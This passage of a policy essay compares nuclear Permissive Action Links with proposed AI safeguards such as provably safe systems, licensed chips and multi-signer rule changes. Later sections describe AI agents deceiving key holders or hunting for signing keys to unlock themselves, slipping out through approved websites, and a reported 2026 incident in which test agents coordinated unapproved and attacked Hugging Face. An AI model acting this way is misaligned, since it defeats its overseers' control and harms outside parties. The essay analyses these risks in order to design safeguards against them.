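| Accident | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
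| Authorized launch | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Total | 1.0% | 0.81% | 1.0% | about 0.34% |

The same lock removes 19 percent of the danger in one case and about two-thirds in the other. A lock removes a fraction s × e of the danger, where s is the share of the danger that comes from unauthorized use and e is the fraction of that use the lock prevents. If s is 20 percent, even a perfect lock removes only 20 percent of the danger. Raising e from 95 percent to 99.9 percent would lower the total only from 0.81 percent to 0.80 percent. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one detonation would fall from about 40 percent to 33 percent in the first case and to 15 percent in the second.

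The table treats the three risks as separate, but each can affect the others. If someone detonated a stolen weapon, the victim might blame another state and retaliate. A lock that prevented the detonation would also prevent the retaliation, so it would be worth somewhat more than the formula implies.

An authorized launch can also make unauthorized use more likely, because a president who orders a limited strike may release codes for later strikes at the same time. The most dangerous code would be what Blair and colleagues call the "universal unlock code", which would let missile crews fire all their weapons. In that case, the locks would have reduced the risk of unauthorized use only until a nuclear war began.

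### What the published estimates measure

The published models provide little evidence about s. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modeled mistaken launches by the United States or Russia. They used fault trees, which map the combinations of failures that could lead to a launch, and treated false alarms as random events occurring at some average rate. The rate of mistaken war then depends on how often alarms occur and how likely leaders are to launch in response, and a PAL affects neither. *What Are the Odds* (2018) estimates the odds of nuclear war arising from a crisis, from an accident or misperception, and from a conventional war. It explicitly excludes unauthorized launches and detonations, as well as wars started by an "insane" president.

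Baum and colleagues give unauthorized detonation its own branch in a model with 14 scenarios, but they decline to put probabilities on any of the scenarios because doing so would take "considerable guesswork". They cite an estimate of 0.034 nuclear terrorist attacks a year by Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear terrorism, who offered it as one reasonable possibility. At that rate, there would be about a 50 percent chance of no attack in 20 years, so the absence of attacks since he published the estimate in 2006 does little to confirm or refute it. His figure includes attacks with weapons that terrorists build themselves, which would not have a government's lock on them.

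The largest survey of experts comes closer. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, about different kinds of detonation. The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys. These are their median estimates for a detonation by 2030, other than a test, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets:

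| Kind of detonation | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate: leaders attack on accurate information | 1.0% (0.1–10%) | 0.5% (0.1–2%) |
| Inadvertent: leaders wrongly believe they are under attack | 1.3% (0.1–10%) | 0.1% (0.01–0.5%) |
| Accidental: controls fail and a weapon explodes without leaders' direction | 1.0% (0.01–10%) | 0.05% (0.01–0.3%) |

Unauthorized use seems to belong in the last row, which also covers bombs that go off in fires and crashes. Adding the medians gives a rough estimate of that row's share of the danger, about 30 percent by the experts' estimates and 8 percent by the superforecasters'. The share from unauthorized use alone must be smaller. The experts also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers for accidental detonation spanning a factor of a thousand.

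A more basic limitation is that the survey's participants were forecasting the danger that remains now that many weapons have locks. A low figure for unauthorized use could mean either that the locks removed a large risk or that the risk was always small.

Participants also expected different kinds of detonation to have different consequences. The median expert would quadruple their forecast probability of a nuclear catastrophe (at least 10 million deaths by 2045) after a deliberate detonation, triple it after an inadvertent one, and leave it unchanged after an accidental one. About half the experts would raise their forecast after an accidental detonation, but roughly 15 percent of participants would lower theirs, some arguing that the shock would make governments more careful. A lock's share of the benefit is therefore probably even smaller when measured in deaths rather than detonations.

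Forecasting sites offer figures that are closer to the question but less reliable. Metaculus' *If there's a non-test detonation of a state's nuclear weapon by 2050* (2021) asks whether the first such detonation will be accidental or unauthorized. The forecast was 20.9 percent when 15 people had answered and later 10 percent with 19. It deserves little weight because it changed so much with so few forecasters. On Metaculus' *Will there be at least 1 fatality due to accidental or unauthorised* (2021), 132 forecasters put the chance of a death from such a detonation by 2024 at 0.1 percent. Nobody died, but that would have been very likely even if the true chance had been 1 percent.

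### Real protection and false confidence

Those who credit the locks can argue that a pilot who takes off without permission can't arm a locked bomb in flight. This argument doesn't depend on statistics about past attempts. Specialists attacked the designs and improved them for decades. Some of the survey participants who gave low forecasts also cited better safety mechanisms as a reason.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that deterrence makes the probability of nuclear war close to zero. If he is right, the case for locks is stronger in one respect, because unauthorized use would make up a larger share of the remaining danger. Deterrence restrains governments that fear retaliation much more than it restrains a thief or a disturbed officer.

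Scott Sagan, also a political scientist, replied to Waltz by pointing to the risks of accidents, false alarms and inadvertent escalation. Some of his best evidence comes from safeguards that caused trouble themselves. In October 1962 a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, reported an intruder that turned out to be a bear. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the alarm for launching aircraft sounded instead of the one for intruders, and nuclear-armed planes headed for the runway. During a blackout in 1965, faulty circuits caused a system for detecting nuclear explosions to indicate two on American soil. These cases show that a protective device can create a new way for things to go wrong, though neither safeguard was a coded lock, so they aren't evidence that PALs were dangerous.

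Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* (2013) is largely about accidents. He obtained a document listing incidents between 1950 and 1968 that involved at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons and included 32 serious accidents. In his review of the book, Blair agrees that officials created an "illusion of safety". These figures are good evidence that the weapons were less safe than the public believed, but only indirect evidence about the locks, because dropping or burning a bomb tests its safety devices and not the code.

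Blair's own evidence is more relevant to control. Christopher Cooke, an officer at a Titan II missile base, gave the Soviets information about launch codes and attack options, and Blair notes that the whole nuclear force used the same ones. The leak involved authorization codes rather than PAL codes, but PALs also depend on people keeping secrets. The Minuteman missiles are a more direct example, because the crews knew the code and so were not restrained by a lock that officials in Washington were counting on.

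Even so, Blair saw some value in the locks and had pressed the Air Force to activate them. His main objection was that the greater danger came from the president's "unfettered authority" and an unstable nuclear posture, as he argued in *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020). His review of Schlosser quotes General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces near the end of the Cold War, describing "a system structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch" under attack.

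Blair and the locks' defenders agree that a closed lock with a secret code is a real barrier. They disagree mainly about how much of the danger came from people without the code. Historians can't settle that by counting near misses, because they disagree about which incidents qualify. Baum and colleagues contrast one study that found many close calls with another that found none since 1945. Even famous cases are uncertain. In the usual account of a false alarm in 1995, President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase after Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket. But a Russian general told Blair that the alarm was over before anyone contacted Yeltsin, and that Yeltsin later staged the episode to look tough.

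False confidence would matter most if it led governments to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. In the first invented case above, the lock lowers the yearly risk by 0.19 percentage points. If leaders who trusted the lock kept more weapons on alert, and this raised the risk of an authorized launch from 0.7 to 0.89 percent, the benefit would be gone. That increase of about 27 percent is large but not absurd. The locks made it easier to disperse weapons in Europe, but much of the dispersal would probably have happened without them, since it began before they were ready. The locks probably reduced the danger overall, but most likely by a modest amount.

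## The search for an equivalent lock for AI, 2020–2026

Jason Matheny reportedly called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI" around 2020. He was then a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body Congress had created in 2018, and the founding director of CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET's *Eye on AI* (2020) lists a podcast from that August in which he discussed export controls and AI safety. The best documentary evidence of what he wanted is the commission's final report and his later Senate testimony.

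*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of NSCAI's final report (2021), recommends that the Defense and Energy departments fund research on features that would keep unauthorized people from using or reprogramming AI-enabled weapons. The United States might then share these features with Russia and China. The chapter mentions the precedent only in an endnote, which dates the sharing of PALs with the Soviet Union to the 1970s, about a decade later than Ding's archival account does. The note adds, "It is not clear if there is an equivalent technology to PALs for AI".

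The commission wanted a technology that would reduce unauthorized or accidental escalation by an AI system without making the system much better at fighting. A PAL meets this standard because it adds nothing to a bomb's range or yield, but many AI safety techniques don't meet it. RAND gives the example of training a system on people's ratings of its answers, which can teach it to respect freedom and equality or to promote Chinese Communist Party ideology. A test of how well a system can hack computers can also help train it to hack them.

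In *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023), by then the head of RAND, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should control exports of the best AI chips but license harmless uses of chips that it could slow down remotely. He also listed, as a possible "moon shot", controls inside chips that would stop anyone from developing large AI models without security safeguards. He did not mention PALs, but a chip that won't work without permission is closer to one than most of what people call AI safety. The commission had wanted to stop outsiders from using a government's weapon, while a locked chip could also stop its own owner from developing a model.

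### Safety by proof

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a more ambitious proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They wanted powerful AI to run only if its hardware and software came with mathematical proofs that they met written specifications. A device would check each program's proof and run the program only if the proof was valid.

The proposal relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Finding a proof can take years of work or an enormous computer search, but a simple program can check it by confirming that each line follows from earlier ones by an allowed rule. Some proof checkers are only a few hundred lines of code, which people can examine thoroughly. We could therefore ask an AI system we don't trust to write a program and prove that the program meets our specification, since the proof would fail the check if the AI cheated.

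Tegmark and Omohundro want to prevent a device from running software that breaks its specification. They assume a very strong opponent, possibly an AI system more capable than any person. Their lock has no code for an officer to keep, because anyone with a valid proof can open it. The person who writes the specification and decides what a program has to prove is in effect the key holder.

Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), which named a broader family of proposals. A guaranteed safe AI system has three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification in the world model.

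Suppose an AI system controls part of an electricity grid. The world model would describe the generators, the lines, and how much demand could vary. The specification might require that no line carry more than its rated load. The AI would propose a plan for the next hour, and the verifier would try to prove that the plan kept every line within its limit for every level of demand the model allowed. If the proof failed, a simpler controller that engineers already trusted would run the grid for that hour.

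The certificate may give a probability instead of a certainty. If it shows that the chance of breaking the specification is at most ε when the world model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters is δ, then

P(violation) ≤ ε + δ.

With ε at one in a million and δ at one in a hundred, the tightest bound on the overall risk is about one percent. A stronger proof that made ε a thousand times smaller would hardly change that. American weapons designers had a similar problem with their two-dimensional models.

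The guarantee rules out violations of the specification within the world model. The opponent is the AI system, including any tendency to exploit gaps in its instructions. The people who approve the world model and the specification hold the key, since a careless change to either could allow a dangerous plan to be proved to meet the specification.

Proof works for small, precisely described software. In 2009 researchers finished a proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, did what its specification required. The proof covered fewer than 10,000 lines of code and took years. It assumed that the hardware behaved correctly and did not cover how long operations took. In 2018 other researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that extract secrets from timing differences in ordinary processors. The seL4 proof remained valid, but it had never covered such attacks.

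Nobody has published a comparable proof about the behavior of a general-purpose AI model in the outside world. Such a model consists of billions of learned numbers, with no readable rules to check one by one. This is partly why proponents often want to verify each action or plan a model produces rather than the model itself. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began a £59 million program on this approach in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the framework's first author. AI systems have since become much better at writing formal proofs, which should make verification easier, but people still have to decide what to prove and whether the world model is accurate enough.

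### Locks on AI chips

Specialized chips are a natural place for a lock on AI, because developers train the largest models on thousands of them at once and only a few companies can design or make the best ones.

James Petrie described a simple version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024). A regulator would issue each chip a digital license for a set amount of use. When the license ran out, the chip would stop until its owner entered a new one. The license would carry a cryptographic signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The owner could deliver the license by hand, much as an officer brings the code to a bomb, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

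Petrie thought that manufacturers could add this to some existing chips within about a year by changing the firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. He acknowledged that people with physical access could attack such a chip, but they might need expensive equipment and would have to repeat the attack on thousands of chips to get enough computing power.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would enforce more detailed rules. Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and colleagues proposed them in an interim report in 2024 and in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). A small processor would monitor the AI chip and block work that broke the rules. A sealed enclosure around both would detect tampering and could make the chip unusable, like the protective covering on later PALs. The designers wanted the system to be open source so that rival companies and governments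 could check it for hidden functions.

To enforce a limit on the size of a training run, chips would have to exchange signed records of their operations and add them up. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations and each chip performed 10¹⁵ a second, one chip would need 10¹¹ seconds, more than 3,000 years, to reach it, so its own record would never look suspicious. Ten thousand chips would reach it in about 116 days. The chips would also have to detect when a developer had split one long run into several short ones.

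A flexHEG is meant to block any computation that breaks its installed rules, and its key holders are the people who can sign new ones. Unlike the owner of an American bomb in Europe, who wanted the lock to work, the owner of an AI chip might try to break it. The owner is therefore the assumed opponent, and may be a company or a government with years to work on the chip.

The 2025 proposal suggested that companies could deploy some version of flexHEGs by 2027, but they are still mainly designs and research projects. The most prominent American bill, the Chip Security Act, would do much less. It would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorized locations, and it was still going through Congress at the end of April 2026, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says that the draft covers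 data center chips, leaves out consumer hardware and avoids suggesting a mandatory kill switch. The bill would forbid features that disable a chip without due process. Location verification might reveal that a chip had been smuggled, but it would not stop the chip from working.

### How an AI model differs from a warhead

The comparison with a PAL depends on whether the lock is for an AI model or for the chips that run it:

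| Feature | Warhead with a PAL | AI model | AI chip with a lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials count it? | Yes | No, because people can copy the file | Yes, though there are millions |
| How often do people use it? | Almost never | Constantly | Constantly |
| What must the lock prevent? | Arming without the code | Many kinds of harm, often hard to define | Computing that breaks a stated rule |
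| Where is the key? | With higher authority | With the developer, if there is one | With a regulator, a manufacturer or a group of signers |
| Could the locked thing attack the lock? | No | Yes | The chip could not, but software running on it might |
| What does one successful bypass give? | One usable weapon | A copy that can run anywhere | One chip, unless the method works on all of them |

Copying is a serious problem for any lock on a model. The PAL is inside the bomb, so a thief who takes the bomb takes the lock too. But someone who steals a model's file can run it on computers without a lock. A developer could encrypt the file with a key that only approved chips hold. If the unencrypted file leaked once, though, nobody could make every copy unusable, whereas officers whose PAL code leaks can recode the weapons they still hold.

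False refusals cause much more trouble when a lock is in constant use. A PAL can stay closed for a bomb's whole life without inconveniencing anyone. Suppose a company's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, take a million actions a day, and a safety check wrongly blocks one harmless action in a thousand. Staff would have to deal with about 1,000 false refusals a day, and they would soon want to loosen the check or turn it off. Strategic Air Command left the Minuteman's lock effectively open even though it caused no such daily nuisance.

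Unlike a warhead, an AI agent might also try to unlock itself, by searching its developer's computers for the signing key or persuading a tired employee to approve a request. Cryptography doesn't help if the agent deceives the key holder into using the key. Developers can keep the key on a machine that no agent can reach and show the key holder independent evidence about each request, but both safeguards become harder to maintain as developers use AI to write their software and summarize the evidence.

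An imperfect chip lock could still be very effective, because someone who wants to train a large model needs thousands of chips, whereas a thief needs to defeat only one PAL to have a usable nuclear weapon. If a technician took a day to open each chip, opening 10,000 of them would take 40 technicians a working year. This advantage disappears if an attacker finds a flaw in the software, because the same few lines of code might then open every chip.

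### Operations that a device can refuse

The closest matches to a PAL are devices that block a precisely defined operation. An armed drone could have a lock that prevents it from firing without a code from its headquarters, which would effectively be a PAL. A chip could run only with a current license, and a network gateway could block an AI agent from connecting to any address outside an approved list. In each case an engineer can define the forbidden event by the device's own inputs and outputs, without predicting what happens afterward.

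A DNA synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA to order, shows how quickly the task can become harder. Engineers could design one to refuse every sequence on a list of known dangerous ones, and might even prove that it did. But to guarantee that it never made anything harmful, they would need to know what every possible sequence does in living bodies, and biologists don't know that.

Andrew Dickson made a similar objection to safety by proof in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof about symbols applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly. For the most serious dangers from AI, an accurate description would have to cover biology, human behavior and many small facts that nobody can measure. Social harms are probably the hardest to describe. To prove that a system will never manipulate voters, we would have to define manipulation mathematically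 and predict how millions of people would respond to what they read.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote both the guaranteed safe AI and the flexHEG proposals, answered such objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argued that supporters can start with limited domains that engineers already model well, and that a guarantee can be useful without covering every harm. The history of PALs supports this reply. Sandia's engineers made it hard to close a circuit without a code, which protected against mutinous colonels whatever their motives. They did this without modeling those motives or the politics of NATO.

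The reply is convincing for a chip or a gateway, but it covers much less than Tegmark and Omohundro promised. They presented proof as the only way to control AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. A gateway that blocks unapproved connections doesn't stop an agent from giving bad medical advice over an approved one. As with nuclear locks, the benefit depends on how much of the total danger the lock addresses, and nobody has a good estimate of that for AI.

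RAND also worries that people may use a safer system in more dangerous ways. A military that trusted its AI more might put it in charge of more important decisions while it was still unreliable. American officials had the same fear about giving PALs to Pakistan. Chip locks could create a similar problem, even though they don't make the chips faster. Matheny wanted the United States to license exports for harmless uses if it could slow the chips down later, so the lock would encourage exports that the United States might otherwise refuse. If the lock then failed, more chips would be in the wrong hands than if nobody had built it.

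### The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's pledge

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI had not told them to attack a real company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

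This act was unauthorized in much the same sense as a pilot taking off with a bomb without orders. But a lock modeled closely on the PAL would already have been open, because OpenAI had started the agents itself. A chip that required a license would also have kept running, since its owner had approved the computing. The useful lock would have sat between the agents and the internet and checked each connection they tried to make.

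A gateway of that kind is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly and perhaps prove correct, but its security would still depend on the approved list. If an approved website passed messages on to other sites, an agent could get out through it even while the gateway worked as designed. Agents also have a great deal of time to look for such a route, and hundreds can look at once. This makes them harder to stop than the lone airman who worried Fred Iklé in 1958, though a barrier against them is still a reasonable engineering goal.

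In February, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed its promise to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company pauses and its rivals don't, the pause may simply put the rivals ahead. The argument against it is that such a promise matters most under competition, so a promise that lapses under competition restrains very little. Either way, the people who made the decision had the authority to make it.

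Suppose Anthropic had built its promise into its own chips, so that they blocked the training of a more powerful model until certain safeguards were in place. If Anthropic had also held the only signing key, it could have signed a new rule in February and carried on. President Eisenhower's advance permissions to his commanders had a similar effect.

So a narrow technical guarantee might have prevented the breach, but not the change of policy. This doesn't tell us which was more dangerous. The breach did immediate damage to another company, while the effect of dropping the promise depends on whether Anthropic would ever have had to keep it and on how its rivals would have responded.

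### Rules that several parties control

A lock could restrain a developer if someone else held the key. A government could require every advanced chip sold in its territory to enforce certain rules, and let only a regulator sign changes to those rules. A developer that wanted to drop a promise would then have to persuade the regulator. It could keep using the unlocked chips it already had, but it could not easily buy more, because so few companies make the best chips.

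Several parties could also share control by requiring a minimum number of signatures. Suppose that five parties each have a 20 percent chance of approving a reckless change and a 90 percent chance of approving a necessary repair, and that they decide independently:

| Signatures required | Chance that a reckless change passes | Chance that a necessary repair passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67% | more than 99.9% |
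| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 99.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 59% |

Three signatures look like a good compromise in this example only if the signers decide independently, and they probably would not. If they were five competing AI companies, the pressure that led one to approve looser rules would probably lead the others to approve them too, and the chance that a reckless change passed could be close to the 20 percent chance that a single company would approve it. A mixed group of companies, regulators and foreign governments would be better, because its members would have different reasons to approve a change. The group could also require more signatures to loosen a rule than to tighten it.

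The five designated signers may not be the only people who can change the rules. A chip usually accepts new firmware if its manufacturer has signed it. If the lock is part of the firmware, the manufacturer could replace the lock without asking the five signers. So could a government that ordered the manufacturer to do it, or a thief who stole the manufacturer's signing key. That key could undermine a chip lock much as the code in the launch centers undermined the Minuteman's. Outsiders would therefore need to check who held every key.

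Governments are harder to bind by rules than companies. The third part of the 2025 flexHEG series, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, considers agreements in which chips automatically enforce internationally approved rules. NSCAI had concluded in 2021 that states could not verify limits on AI-enabled weapons, because inspectors would need access to secret code. A trusted chip might avoid this problem by confirming that a computation had stayed within the rules without revealing the computation.

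Each government would first have to believe that the chip had no hidden functions, which Pakistan had worried about in American PALs. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, over alleged security risks in a chip it sold in China. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied the next month in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that the company's chips had none of these and should not have them. He argued that a built-in switch would help hackers.

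Publishing the design would help, but a government would also need to know that the chips it received matched it. Its inspectors could take some apart. If one percent of a large shipment had an extra circuit, and they examined 300 chips chosen at random, they would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one altered chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). They would still have to recognize the extra circuit among billions of others.

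The parties would also have to decide what happened when they disagreed. If chips stopped working without regular new signatures, any group large enough to block the signatures could shut down another country's AI industry, which few governments would accept. If the chips instead kept following their old rules, no one could use them for blackmail, but a dangerous gap in the rules would stay open until enough signers agreed to close it.

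Even a well-designed lock would mainly give other governments time to respond if a state broke the agreement. The state could have its laboratories try to open the enclosures, as Ukraine might have done with the Soviet locks, or it could make new chips without locks if it had advanced factories. Other governments would need to watch the factories and agree in advance how to respond if one began making unlocked chips. The flexHEG proposal argues that an agreement could be stable if states feared an AI catastrophe enough to prefer mutual limits to a race. A group of governments that shared the keys would become the new legitimate principal, as a president and a second official would with a shared code. The group could still vote unanimously for a reckless rule, and the chips would enforce it.
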